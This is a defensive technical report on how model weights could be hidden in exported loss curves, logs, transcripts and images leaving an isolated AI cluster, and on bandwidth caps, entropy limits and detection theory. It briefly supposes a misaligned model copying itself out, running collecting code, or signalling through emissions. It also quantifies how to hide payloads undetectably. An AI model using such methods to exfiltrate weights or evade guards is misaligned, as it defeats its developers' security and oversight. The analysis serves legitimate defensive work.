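# Detecting Concealed Model Weight Data in Permitted Outbound Research Traffic

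## How could stolen weights leave inside permitted research data?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A developer that fears theft can keep the weights on an isolated cluster, a group of computers with no connection to outside networks. Researchers using the cluster still need their results, so some data has to leave it, such as measurements, logs, charts and test scores. An attacker with access to the cluster could hide fragments of the weights in that permitted data. The defender then has to find the fragments or prevent the attacker from getting enough of them out to matter.

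Suppose a researcher trains a model on such a cluster and exports the loss curve to share with colleagues. The export is a table that lists the loss at each training step, a number that measures how far the model's predictions were from the correct answers. An attacker has tampered with the logging software so that the last two digits of each loss value encode a small piece of the model's weights. A true loss of 2.31452, for example, is recorded as 2.31478. A chart drawn from the table looks normal because the change is far smaller than the thickness of the plotted line. The table still accurately shows her colleagues how the training went, but anyone who knows how to read the last digits can recover some of the weights.

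### Why the weights are worth stealing, and why data must still leave

The research organisation RAND (2024), in a study that drew on interviews with 32 experts, singled out the weights because they hold the results of nearly all the computing power, training data and improvements in method that a developer spends money on. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids those costs but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, its structure before training, but this is a much smaller secret and might be inferred from the weights. The owner also loses control for good, since nobody can recall a copy or enforce restrictions on its use.

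The size of frontier models favours the defender. They already took up terabytes by RAND's 2024 estimates, so a single table of losses could hold only a tiny fraction of one model's weights. The attacker has to send many items, send large ones, or take a long time.

A cluster that released no data would be safe from this kind of theft but nearly useless. Even the strictest of RAND's benchmarks allows some data out. It calls for training, and any research that needs direct access to the weights, to take place in a completely isolated network. Several people must review and approve every extraction from that network, including paper documents and USB drives, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month by all routes combined. Ordinary AI data centres are far more open. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards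 and Technology (NIST), describes data transfer nodes, which are gateways built to move data in and out at high speed without interrupting training. It lists model theft among the major threats to such centres, describes monitoring and logging at these nodes as essential, and notes that some high-security centres can limit the rate of traffic there.

Every item leaving the isolated cluster must pass through the outbound guard, a device or service that checks, alters or refuses it. Guards date from the late 1970s, when engineers built them to remove sensitive information from data leaving classified systems. One early design sent exported email to a human reviewer. Unlike a firewall, which mainly decides which network services may connect, a guard examines the information itself. It can check whether a file is of a permitted type, has a valid format, contains forbidden phrases and was signed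 by the right person. Designers also try to keep the part of the guard that must work correctly small enough for others to verify.

Such checks would do little to catch the tampered loss curve, because the file is a table with its columns in order, its values are plausible for a training run, and the researcher who signed it is entitled to export it.

### The threat model

The attacker controls some of the software inside the boundary, or a person who works there, and can read at least part of the weights and influence at least some of the outgoing data. A partner outside sees the released items and knows how to read them because the two agreed on a method and a secret key beforehand. The guard between them works as designed, and the attacker has not tampered with it.

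RAND catalogued 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. Several could provide such a foothold, including tampering with the machine-learning software that the developer installs, bribing or blackmailing employees, and getting an accomplice hired. RAND's experts disagreed about many things, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

The attacker's resources matter too. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion and can draw on a state's infrastructure. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels defined by RAND, which judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach it. The standard comes from a non-profit task force that wants developers to have the option of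 SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, and its details may well change because it is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026).

Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models among the possible insiders. A model might try to copy itself out if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, or if an outsider has compromised it. Their draft contains no measures specific to this case because they consider it largely covered by defences against states. It makes little difference to the guard whether a spy or a model altered the digits in a loss curve, since the resulting file is the same.

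Assuming that the guard is honest is generous, because an organisation that can corrupt hardware suppliers could also try to compromise the guard. The assumption is still useful because it isolates the question of whether a guard in perfect working order can find the hidden digits. If it cannot, a compromised guard will not find them either.

### Two boundaries

The SL5 Standard divides the developer's systems into an outer part, the SL5 Network, and an inner part, the Weight Enclaves. The SL5 Network has no connection to any external network, though it may span several sites joined by encrypted links. The Weight Enclaves are isolated subnetworks within it for systems that need direct access to protected weights. These systems train, fine-tune or run the models, or let researchers study the models' inner workings. Each enclave is in a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed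 software may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively.

This makes it hard to gain a foothold in an enclave, though an attacker need not bring in a foreign program. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which someone combines individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data. In RAND's example, code that reads out one weight at a time looks modest, but a user can run it repeatedly until it has read them all.

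The wider SL5 Network has looser controls. Researchers can test ideas there using code that has not passed full human review, and the protected models can write experiments and have them run there on confined machines with few privileges.

A loss curve that leaves a Weight Enclave therefore lands first in the wider network, still behind the outer boundary. The attacker's partner has to collect it there or further out. A partner in the wider network would be a second foothold, either a compromised machine or a disloyal employee, and should be easier to arrange than the foothold inside the enclave because the rules are less strict. A misaligned model might act at both ends, since its outputs cross the enclave's boundary and code it wrote runs on the other side. This is an inference from the layout, and such code is confined partly to make this difficult. Whoever collects the fragments in the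 wider network must still get them across the outer boundary, which no network connection crosses.

In the second case, the partner waits until someone legitimately shares the data further, for instance in a published paper or a file for a contractor. Waiting is risky for the attacker because a colleague might round the losses to two decimals for publication and unknowingly destroy everything hidden in the later digits.

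An outbound guard can operate at either boundary, but it is more valuable at the enclave's, because a fragment that has crossed that boundary is already beyond the strictest controls.

### Carriers, payloads and entropy

An exported loss curve can be a carrier, a permitted item in which other data might be hidden. A fragment of the weights hidden in the last digits of the curve's values is the payload. A competent attacker compresses the payload to save room, then encrypts it, which makes it look like random digits to anyone without the key.

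Steganography hides data in a carrier so that an observer cannot tell that anything is hidden. Encryption alone does not conceal that a file exists, so an observer can block an encrypted file without being able to read it.

"Covert channel" is a broader term for any way of sending information through something not meant to carry it. The timing of messages can serve as one. So can radio emissions from the hardware, which a guard that inspects files cannot stop. Thiergart and colleagues note that an advanced AI model might be able to communicate by varying its machines' electromagnetic emissions, and they require shielded racks in the enclaves partly for this reason.

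How much a carrier can hide depends on how unpredictable its contents are. The measure of this is entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe an item drawn from a known distribution. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has two equally likely outcomes and an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because an observer who always guesses heads will usually be right. A coin with heads on both sides has zero entropy.

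A four-digit number works the same way. If all 10,000 values from 0000 to 9999 are equally likely, its entropy is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. If the observer already knows the first two digits, only 100 values remain possible and the entropy falls to about 6.6 bits, although the number still has four digits. Entropy depends on what the observer already knows as well as on the length of the item.

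The loss curve resembles the second situation. Losses usually change gradually, so someone who has seen the neighbouring lines can predict the leading digits of the next one fairly well but can hardly predict the last digits, which is why the attacker in the example chose them. By the same arithmetic, if the attacker can choose only among 100 values for the last two digits, those digits can convey at most 6.6 bits per line, whatever the encoding.

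### Why a one-way link does not solve the problem

Isolated networks often use one-way links, hardware that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which the SL5 Standard builds on, lists them as a way to control information flow. They work well for sending monitoring logs to a separate network, because an intruder cannot reach back and edit the logs, and RAND recommends them for this purpose at its fourth security level.

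One-way links do little to stop hidden data from leaving. A link that only carries data into the cluster lets no results out. A link that only carries data out delivers a tampered loss curve just as it would a genuine one, because it restricts the direction of traffic, not the content. The outbound link does stop the attacker's partner from using it to send back instructions or confirm which fragments have arrived, but an attacker who settled the method in advance can manage without either.

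### Finding hidden data and limiting it

The guard therefore has to deal with the content, either by trying to find hidden data or by limiting how much anyone could hide.

Finding hidden weights means judging whether a particular item contains them. Software may scan a loss curve for statistical oddities, a human reviewer may consider whether the file makes sense, or trusted equipment may recompute the values and compare them. Any of these checks can raise a false alarm, which delays honest research and gets noticed. They can also miss hidden weights, and because misses go unnoticed, it is hard for a defender to know how well the detection is working.

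The guard can limit how much data a file can hide without deciding whether the file was tampered with. For example, it could round every loss in every table from five decimals to two, which would erase anything hidden in the last three digits. Researchers who need those digits would lose them too. An attacker may still be able to hide data by slightly changing the remaining digits, and small amounts add up over thousands of files.

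Thiergart and colleagues rely mainly on a hardware cap on outbound traffic to limit leaks even when detection fails. They list monitoring for steganography among several additional measures but give no method for it. Their detailed rules for automated screening, quarantine and human review cover incoming data, such as poisoned training data. They concede that the best available screening of that kind is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, but this does not show how well screening would detect weights hidden in outgoing files.

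RAND reports a heated debate among its experts over limiting the output rate of systems with access to the weights. Some thought such limits were extremely useful and need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmful to that work. RAND nevertheless included them in its benchmarks. Limits probably do less harm to the work of a research cluster than to a system that serves the public, because a research team can often make do with a summary of its results, while a public system has to send out text all day. Their effectiveness depends on how much data an attacker needs to take and how much can be hidden in the permitted files.

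## How much data must be hidden, and how much room do research outputs offer?

The time a theft takes depends on the size of the payload, the rate at which data leaves the cluster, and the hidden share, meaning the fraction of the outgoing data that the attacker can turn into payload:

time to steal = payload size / (outbound rate × hidden share)

Suppose the weights fill 1 terabyte (TB), which is 8 trillion bits, and the outbound link carries 1 million bits per second (1 Mbit/s), less than most home internet connections. If every outgoing bit is payload (a hidden share of 1), the theft takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At 10,000 bits per second (10 kbit/s), it takes about 25 years. An attacker on the faster link who can use only one bit in a hundred also needs about 25 years.

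No attacker could sustain a hidden share of 1 for long, because no genuine results would leave the cluster and the researchers would complain. The figure is still useful to a defender because a limit calculated from it holds for any hiding method.

The formula simplifies one from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which studied servers that answer the public. In that paper, the attacker opens many user accounts and collects hidden data from the replies, so the outbound rate is the rate per account multiplied by the number of accounts. The paper assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, and that the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the attack each day. The attacker's chance of finishing a theft that takes T days is then (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1 per cent (an invented figure), a 93-day theft succeeds about 39 per cent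 of the time and a 23-day theft succeeds about 79 per cent of the time. A fixed p is a crude assumption, because an attacker who alters more of each file is probably easier to notice.

### How small the payload can get

The thief can shrink the weights before sending them. Developers often store each parameter, or single weight, in 16 bits, so a 1 TB model in that form has 500 billion parameters. Quantisation rounds each parameter to one of a smaller set of values. Using 4 bits per parameter allows 16 values and shrinks the model to about 250 GB, plus a little for the scale factors that groups of parameters share. At 1 Mbit/s, the theft takes 23 days instead of 93.

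Large models lose little quality when stored in a 4-bit format. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that needs at least 646 GB of memory in an 8-bit format and 370 GB in a 4-bit one. With the 4-bit format, its average score over eleven tests fell from 78.95 to 78.19. The largest losses, about 2.5 points each, were on two sets of maths problems.

Other work also found that quantization harms reasoning more than general knowledge, and small models more than large ones. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that scores on general tests usually changed little at 4 bits. On reasoning tasks, a model with 30 billion parameters mostly lost less than 4 points, while one with 4 billion did much worse on a set of competition maths problems. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026), however, describes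 4-bit weights as a significant challenge in tests on models of about 7 billion parameters. Because frontier models are far larger than that, a defender should assume that a 4-bit copy is nearly as good as the original.

Quality falls steeply below 4 bits if the thief wants to run the compressed model as it is. *Right On Q* (2026) reports an average score of 67.58 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters at full precision. The best method compared scored 60.77 at 3 bits and 45.24 at 2 bits, while GPTQ, an older and widely used method, scored 16.14 and 2.49. A frontier model would probably lose less quality than a model this small.

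However, a thief can compress weights further than ordinary quantisation does, because a company serving customers needs a model that runs fast straight away, while a thief can accept a slow and costly repair after the weights arrive. Brown and colleagues estimate that this allows compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss. In their main experiment, they compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After further training, its accuracy on a broad knowledge test was only 1.6 per cent lower. They call this sixteenfold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to fourteen.

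The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker. It comes from the numerical error in the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, and a small error does not prove that the repaired model would still work well. None of the models tested was close to frontier size. Larger models did seem easier to compress, which would make defense harder if the trend continues.

The table shows the transfer time at each level of compression, starting from 1 TB of 16-bit weights and assuming that every bit is payload.

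| Form of the weights | Payload | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Time at 10 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 1 TB | 93 days | 25 years |
| 4 bits per parameter | 250 GB | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| Sixteenfold compression | 62.5 GB | 5.8 days | 1.6 years |
| Hundredfold compression | 10 GB | 22 hours | 93 days |

Brown and colleagues also looked at ways to make the weights harder to compress. Of the defences they tested, they preferred a forensic watermark, a mark in the weights that lets the owner trace a stolen copy. It takes few resources and is fairly robust, but it only helps after the weights have been stolen.

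### How large current models are

It is hard to say whether 1 TB is a realistic size, because the leading American developers do not publish the sizes of their models. The best public reference point is an open-weight model, which anyone may download. The model card *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and reports scores close to those of leading closed models on many tests. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 TB, which would take 130 days to send at 1 Mbit/s. Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights, so a thief could not shrink it another fourfold by storing each parameter in fewer bits.

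For closed models, only estimates of size are available, and they vary widely. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tried to infer sizes from the number of obscure facts a model can recall, reasoning that a larger network can store more facts. He estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a re-analysis of his data, identified two serious problems. His code raised negative scores to zero, although his paper said it did not, and this inflated the scores of the small models used for comparison. About 9 per cent of the questions also had ambiguous or wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion.

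The re-analysis presents 1.5 trillion parameters as evidence that the method is fragile, not as a reliable estimate. Li largely agreed. He reran his calculation with different scoring rules and comparison models, got results for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and concluded that "no single point estimate is honest". At 4 bits per parameter, his original estimate corresponds to about 4.9 TB, which would take about 449 days to send at 1 Mbit/s. The corrected figure corresponds to about 0.75 TB, or 69 days. GPT-5.5 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model.

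This uncertainty matters more to outsiders than to the defender, who knows the exact size of the protected model. Below, we use 1 TB as a round figure for a frontier model, which is roughly the size of a model with 2 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits per parameter. A defender with a smaller model has less time to detect the theft.

### Upload limits and bandwidth caps

Model weights take up much more space than most secrets a company wants to protect, such as emails or source code. In 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed using their size to defend against theft. Brown and colleagues describe the idea as limiting uploads from a model's servers to the minimum that customers need.

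Greenblatt argued that a developer's best model would probably not write vastly more tokens than it has parameters, because a developer that expected much heavier use should spend more on training a better model. Text also compresses well, and the servers don't need to send users' prompts back. If the compressed output over the model's useful life is smaller than the weights, a limit on outbound data can let all of that output through and still be too small for someone to steal the weights.

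He later found the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favour smaller models that reason at length before they answer, which leaves a thief less data to smuggle out. He thought this weakened the strategy less than it seemed to, because users normally need to receive only the answer, not the reasoning.

There was good evidence for the shift to smaller models at the time. *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, both probably about a tenth the size of GPT-4. At 4 bits per parameter, 200 billion parameters take up only 100 GB. Epoch AI did not expect models to keep shrinking. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, suggests that it was right, though one open model cannot establish that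 closed models have stopped shrinking too.

Thiergart and colleagues apply the same idea to the Weight Enclaves in control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", of the SL5 Standard. They rely mainly on the control's hardware bandwidth cap, which limits how many bits may leave in a given time. Additional measures in the control include monitoring for steganography, accounting for the bandwidth used, and analyzing traffic patterns.

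The control prescribes no number. Each developer sets the cap according to the size of its model and the threat it expects, so that theft becomes infeasible "within acceptable time scales". Rearranging the formula gives the figure:

highest safe rate = payload size / (required time × hidden share)

A developer that wants to protect a 250 GB payload for two years, and makes no assumption about what share of its traffic is hidden data, can allow about 340 MB of outbound traffic a day. For a 62.5 GB payload, the limit is about 86 MB a day. The cap therefore depends as much on the compression level as on the size of the model, and a developer that uses the 16-bit size in its calculation will set the cap several times too high.

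SC-7(10) assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where this is false, Thiergart and colleagues require alternative controls but do not specify any. They do suggest ways to keep the outputs small. Systems that need a lot of data can run inside the enclave, so that the data never crosses the boundary. Software in the enclave can combine results, extract only what researchers need, or remove a model's reasoning from its answers before sending them. A protected model could also send out only the plan for an experiment and leave weaker models in the wider network to carry it out.

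Larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media, which the cap does not cover. Thiergart and colleagues mention one speculative use, a daily exchange of gradients between sites that train a model together. Gradients are the corrections that training applies to the weights, one for each parameter, so a disk that can hold a full set could also hold a whole model. A separate control in the standard, on isolating system components, specifies "appropriate physical safeguards" for such media. RAND's strictest benchmark is tighter in this respect, because its limit of 50 GB a month covers all routes. At that rate, 1 TB takes 20 months, but 250 GB takes only five.

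### How slow a leak has to be

A cap delays a theft but does not stop it outright. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) divides thefts into three regimes according to what a defender can do with the extra time.

- In fast exfiltration the weights are gone before anyone can step in. An attacker who controls 10,000 servers, for example, could have each of them send a ten-thousandth of the weights.
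- Intermediate exfiltration takes days or weeks, which gives a response team the chance to notice the leak and stop it.
- Slow exfiltration takes months or years, and by the time the thief has all the pieces the model may no longer be worth having.

Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a 1 TB model on servers that send out 1,000 GB a day. The weights could leave in about a day, and the researchers aim to extend this to more than 200 days by checking the model's replies against a recomputation. They consider even an imperfect check useful because it forces the attacker to choose between sending data quickly, which risks discovery, and sending so little at a time that the theft takes much longer.

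The regimes have no sharp boundaries, and compression can move a theft from one to another. At 1 Mbit/s, 16-bit weights take three months to send, while a copy compressed sixteenfold takes less than a week. The intermediate regime also helps only a defender who monitors the traffic and notices the leak in time to stop it.

Slow exfiltration is safe only if the stolen model loses its value over time. That is plausible if the thief is a commercial rival who wants to match the best product on the market. Slow exfiltration is less reassuring if the danger is a capability, such as helping with cyberattacks, that a two-year-old model still has. A developer worried about this needs a longer required time in the formula, and hence a lower cap.

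### Where each carrier gets its unpredictability

The remaining quantity is the hidden share. To avoid notice, an attacker must leave the predictable parts of a file alone and replace only the unpredictable parts. Rinberg and colleagues note that, in text written by language models, known methods can hide almost as many bits as the text's entropy. Applying the same limit to other research files is an inference, but it gives a reasonable first estimate of how much each could hide.

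**Loss curves.** Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so two runs of the same experiment produce slightly different losses. Parallel processors add small rounding differences, and both effects help make the last digits hard to predict. Research software often records each value in 32 bits, enough for about seven significant digits, which is more than most readers look at. If two digits per line are free, as in the earlier example, each line can hold 6.6 bits and a curve of 10,000 steps can hold about 8 kilobytes. The attacker would need about 120 million such curves to hide 1 TB.

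**Logs.** A log records what software did and when. Its unpredictable parts include exact times, durations, memory addresses, and the order in which machines reported. If a 100-byte line has a time stamp ending in three unpredictable digits, those digits can hide about 10 bits, a little over 1 per cent of the line. Free-text messages can hide more, and clusters can produce enormous quantities of logs.

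**Evaluation transcripts** contain researchers' questions to a model and the model's answers. The questions usually come from a fixed list, so a guard that has the list can predict them completely. The answers vary because the software picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. When the temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token, so the answer is largely predictable.

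The random choice comes from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. Someone with the same model, question and seed should therefore be able to reproduce the answer, so for that person the text has hardly any entropy. In practice, small rounding differences in the hardware often make repeated runs diverge, so some unpredictability remains.

**Images.** A photograph contains random noise from the camera's sensor, and an image from a generative model usually starts as random noise. Rinberg and colleagues use images as their basic example of steganography because changing the lowest bit of each colour value makes no visible difference. An uncompressed colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 3 million of these bits, which can hold 375 kilobytes of hidden data.

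Research images are often charts, which have much less natural randomness than photographs. Plotting software draws a chart from a table and a few settings, so anyone who has both can redraw it almost exactly. The white background has no noise, so a program would easily detect data hidden in its lowest bits by checking for pixels that aren't pure white, even though a reader wouldn't see the difference.

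**Encrypted files.** To a guard without the key, each byte of a well-encrypted file has the full 8 bits of entropy, so an attacker can fill the whole file with payload and needs no steganography. Compressed archives look almost as random, but the guard can unpack them and examine their contents.

### An invented day of research traffic

The total of these amounts depends on what a cluster sends out, and developers do not publish such figures. As a hypothetical example, suppose that in one day researchers complete 1,000 training runs and export 10 metrics from each, recorded at each of 10,000 steps. That makes 100 million 32-bit values, or 0.4 GB. They also export 5 GB of logs, 2 GB of evaluation transcripts and 1 GB of uncompressed images, but no encrypted files. The day's total is 8.4 GB, an average of 0.78 Mbit/s.

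If the cluster's entire daily output were payload, sending 1 TB would take about 119 days, a 250 GB copy about 30 days, and a 62.5 GB copy just over a week. At that rate, the cluster would release about 250 GB a month, five times what RAND's strictest benchmark allows.

A careful attacker would hide no more data in each carrier than its natural unpredictability allows. The next table uses the rough figures above and the assumption that a transcript token takes up 4 bytes and has 1 bit of entropy.

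| Carrier | Volume per day | Assumed room | Payload per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curves and other metrics | 0.4 GB | 6.6 bits per value | 83 MB |
| Logs | 5 GB | 10 bits per 100-byte line | 62 MB |
| Evaluation transcripts | 2 GB | 1 bit per token | 62 MB |
| Images | 1 GB | 1 bit in 8 | 125 MB |
| Total | 8.4 GB | | about 330 MB |

The hidden share is now about 4 per cent. Stealing 1 TB takes roughly eight years, a 250 GB copy two years and a 62.5 GB copy six months. Images offer the most room for hidden data, although they make up only an eighth of the traffic, while logs offer little for their size. Different assumptions would easily change this order. If the images were all charts, for instance, the attacker could hide far less data in them without leaving traces.

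An attacker who controls the logging software can also increase the volume of traffic by making the software write longer logs or record more metrics. Unless someone asks why the files have grown, they can carry a larger payload, and only a cap on traffic volume can rule this out.

The careful attacker would need two years to send out the 250 GB copy, the same time as under the cap of 340 MB a day calculated earlier, but this figure is much less certain. Under the cap, the transfer takes two years even if every outgoing bit is payload. With 8.4 GB leaving each day, it takes that long only if the attacker keeps the payload to 4 per cent of the traffic or less, and the defender has to rely on the guard to notice anything above that.

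## When is hidden data detectable in principle?

The guard sees a finished file and has to decide whether an attacker altered what the cluster's software wrote. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) traces the scientific study of this problem to 1983, when Simmons described two prisoners who plan an escape through messages that the warden monitors. If the warden notices a code, he puts both in solitary confinement. Here, the guard is the warden, and the prisoners are the attacker inside the cluster and the partner outside.

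Later researchers worked out how well a warden can detect hidden data, whatever test he uses. Most of them studied images, text or abstract strings of symbols, so applying their results to loss curves and logs is an inference.

### Telling two distributions apart

Suppose honest files follow a probability distribution C and altered files follow a distribution S. The defender's detection rule flags an honest file with probability α (a false alarm) and passes an altered file with probability β (a miss). If C and S are identical, every rule flags honest and altered files equally often, so a flag gives no evidence that a file was altered.

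Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measured the difference between the two distributions by their relative entropy:

D(C‖S) = sum over all possible files x of C(x) log₂ [C(x) / S(x)]

If honest software is twice as likely as the attacker to produce a particular file, that file provides one bit of evidence for honesty. Relative entropy is the average of this evidence over the files honest software produces, and it is zero only when the attacker produces each file with the same probability as honest software.

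In Cachin's definition, a hiding method is secure to within e bits if the relative entropy is at most e, and perfectly secure if it is zero. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates the definition and two of its assumptions: the attacker, the partner and the guard all know the honest distribution, and the guard is passive, meaning it inspects files without changing them.

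For example, suppose each line of a log ends in a bit, and honest software sets that bit to 1 on 56 per cent of lines. An attacker replaces it with a bit of encrypted payload, which looks random, so it is 1 on 50 per cent of lines. The relative entropy is 0.56 log₂(0.56/0.50) + 0.44 log₂(0.44/0.50), or about 0.01 bits per line.

Small values like this limit every possible guard. A verdict on a file cannot contain more evidence than the file itself, so the relative entropy between verdicts on honest files and verdicts on altered files is also at most e:

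α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ e

If a guard never flags an unaltered file, α is zero and the formula reduces to β ≥ 2⁻ᵉ, so the guard misses an altered file with probability at least 2⁻ᵉ.

The relative entropies of independent files add up. If each altered file differs from honest ones by 0.01 bits, ten files differ by 0.1 bits, and a guard that never raises a false alarm misses the attack with probability at least 0.93. A guard with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent still misses at least 90 per cent of such attacks. Over 1,000 files the total reaches 10 bits, and the minimum miss probability for a guard with no false alarms falls to about 0.001.

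That low floor of 0.001 makes detection possible but does not guarantee it. In 1,000 lines of the log, honest software sets about 560 final bits to 1, while the attacker's payload sets about 500, and either count typically varies by about 16. A guard that flags any batch with fewer than 530 ones wrongly accuses about 3 per cent of honest batches and misses about 3 per cent of attacks. However, honest software can produce any sequence of bits by chance, so a guard that must never accuse an honest batch has to pass every batch and misses every attack.

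Rinberg and colleagues define security using the relative entropy in the other direction, averaged over altered files. If that value is at most e, a guard that catches every altered file also flags an honest file with probability at least 2⁻ᵉ.

### What an attacker can do by sampling

An attacker who knows the honest distribution exactly can reduce the relative entropy to zero. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, explains that such an attacker can generate an image from the secret message instead of altering an existing one. An encrypted message looks random, so it can replace the random choices normally used to generate the image.

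*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that perfect security is achievable for any source with finite memory, where each symbol depends only on a limited number of earlier ones. As blocks of symbols grow longer, the number of hidden bits per symbol approaches the source's entropy.

Nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of most real files. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in the first version of their paper, proved that an attacker who can draw samples of honest files can hide data without such a formula, and that no efficient observer, meaning one limited to a realistic amount of computing, will recognise it. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but too hard to reverse in practice. Most cryptographers believe that they do, and much of modern encryption depends on it. Cachin's bound, by contrast,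 applies even to an observer with unlimited computing power.

In the journal version, the theorem holds even when the guard knows the honest distribution, the hiding method and every earlier message, and can choose what the attacker hides. The guard lacks only the secret key. The honest distribution can also depend on what came before, which suits research data because each row of a loss table has a step number one higher than the last. Cachin's own construction, though, relies on every order of the items being equally likely. Hopper and colleagues add that an "item" can be an action or the length of a pause, not just a file.

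Rinberg and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of false alarms. For any efficient guard with a false-alarm rate α, there is a hiding method that the guard catches with probability at most α + δ, where δ is the small chance of breaking the underlying cryptography. A guard that accuses 1% of honest files would thus accuse little more than 1% of files altered by that method, and making the guard stricter would raise both rates together.

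The theorem has practical limits, however. The attacker in the proof selects files rather than changing them, drawing honest samples until one happens to convey the right bits. Hiding 8 bits in one selection takes about 256 draws, and hiding 20 bits takes about a million. Hopper and colleagues prove that a method that must work for every source, and knows the source only through samples, cannot do much better. Attackers can reduce the number of draws by hiding a few bits at a time, if they can sample small pieces of a file separately.

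The proof also assumes perfect sampling, which means the attacker must be able to draw independent samples and to return to the same point and draw again. Hopper and colleagues warn that a human source may be unable to do this, and that a real warden would take advantage of that.

A US Department of Defense guide to covert channels recommends limiting the bandwidth of channels that are impractical to eliminate, and auditing them to detect any use. Hopper and colleagues introduce their work by asking whether an auditor could actually detect such use. Their theorem gives a reason to doubt this for any channel whose honest traffic an attacker can sample, but it does not weaken the case for limiting bandwidth.

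### The entropy ceiling

Even a perfectly hidden payload has a maximum size. In an appendix, Rinberg and colleagues prove that a partner cannot always recover a payload without error if the payload's entropy exceeds the entropy of the files carrying it, rounded up to a whole bit.

The proof uses Claude Shannon's 1948 result that no encoding can store data in fewer bits, on average, than the data's entropy. Suppose a file with 100 bits of entropy could always deliver a random payload of 150 bits. Someone could then store the payload in about 100 bits by compressing the file, which contradicts Shannon's result. Encryption does not help the attacker, because an encrypted payload is as hard to compress as random data.

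The entropy of the files an attacker sends limits how much data they can hide in them. To stay perfectly hidden, the attacker has to match the distribution of honest files, so the limit becomes the entropy of honest files. The previous section's estimate of 330 MB of payload a day is based on this principle and on rough guesses for the entropy of each carrier.

A report of 1,000 independent test results, of which 90 per cent are normally passes, can carry a perfectly hidden payload of at most about 470 bits, because each result has an entropy of 0.47 bits. An attacker who makes half the tests fail can send 1,000 bits, but anyone who knows the usual pass rate will notice. If the format permits only a pass or a fail for each test, 1,000 bits is the limit even for an attacker who does not mind being noticed.

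The theorem of Hopper and colleagues guarantees less than the ceiling allows because it uses the min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the most likely outcome's probability. For a test that passes 90 per cent of the time, the min-entropy is 0.15 bits, or about 150 bits for the whole report. An attacker who knows more about the distribution than samples alone reveal may be able to hide between 150 and 470 bits.

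### The square root law

So far we have assumed that the attacker imitates honest files perfectly. Attackers who hide data in photographs cannot do this, because nobody has an exact model of how a camera and a scene produce an image. Their alterations leave small statistical errors, and a guard can accumulate this evidence over many files.

The payload such attackers can safely hide grows only with the square root of the amount of carrier. As *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) illustrates, an attacker with four times as much carrier can hide only twice as much payload at the same risk of detection, so each part of the carrier holds half as much as before.

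The log example shows why. Suppose the attacker does not know that 56 per cent of honest final bits are ones, and replaces some of them with random-looking payload. Each replacement lowers the expected number of ones by 0.06. In a log of n lines, the honest count naturally varies by about 0.5√n, so the attacker can keep the expected shift within this range by replacing up to about 8.3√n bits. Replacing the same fraction of a longer log would be riskier, because the shift grows in proportion to n while the natural variation grows only with √n.

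An attacker who knows that 56 per cent of the bits are normally 1 can encode the payload to match, so counting the 1s will not reveal it. The encoding reduces capacity by only about 1 per cent, because each bit still carries 0.99 bits of entropy.

| Lines in the log | Payload with the wrong model | Payload with the right model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 830 bits | about 9,900 bits |
| 1 million | about 8,300 bits | about 990,000 bits |
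| 100 million | about 83,000 bits | about 99 million bits |

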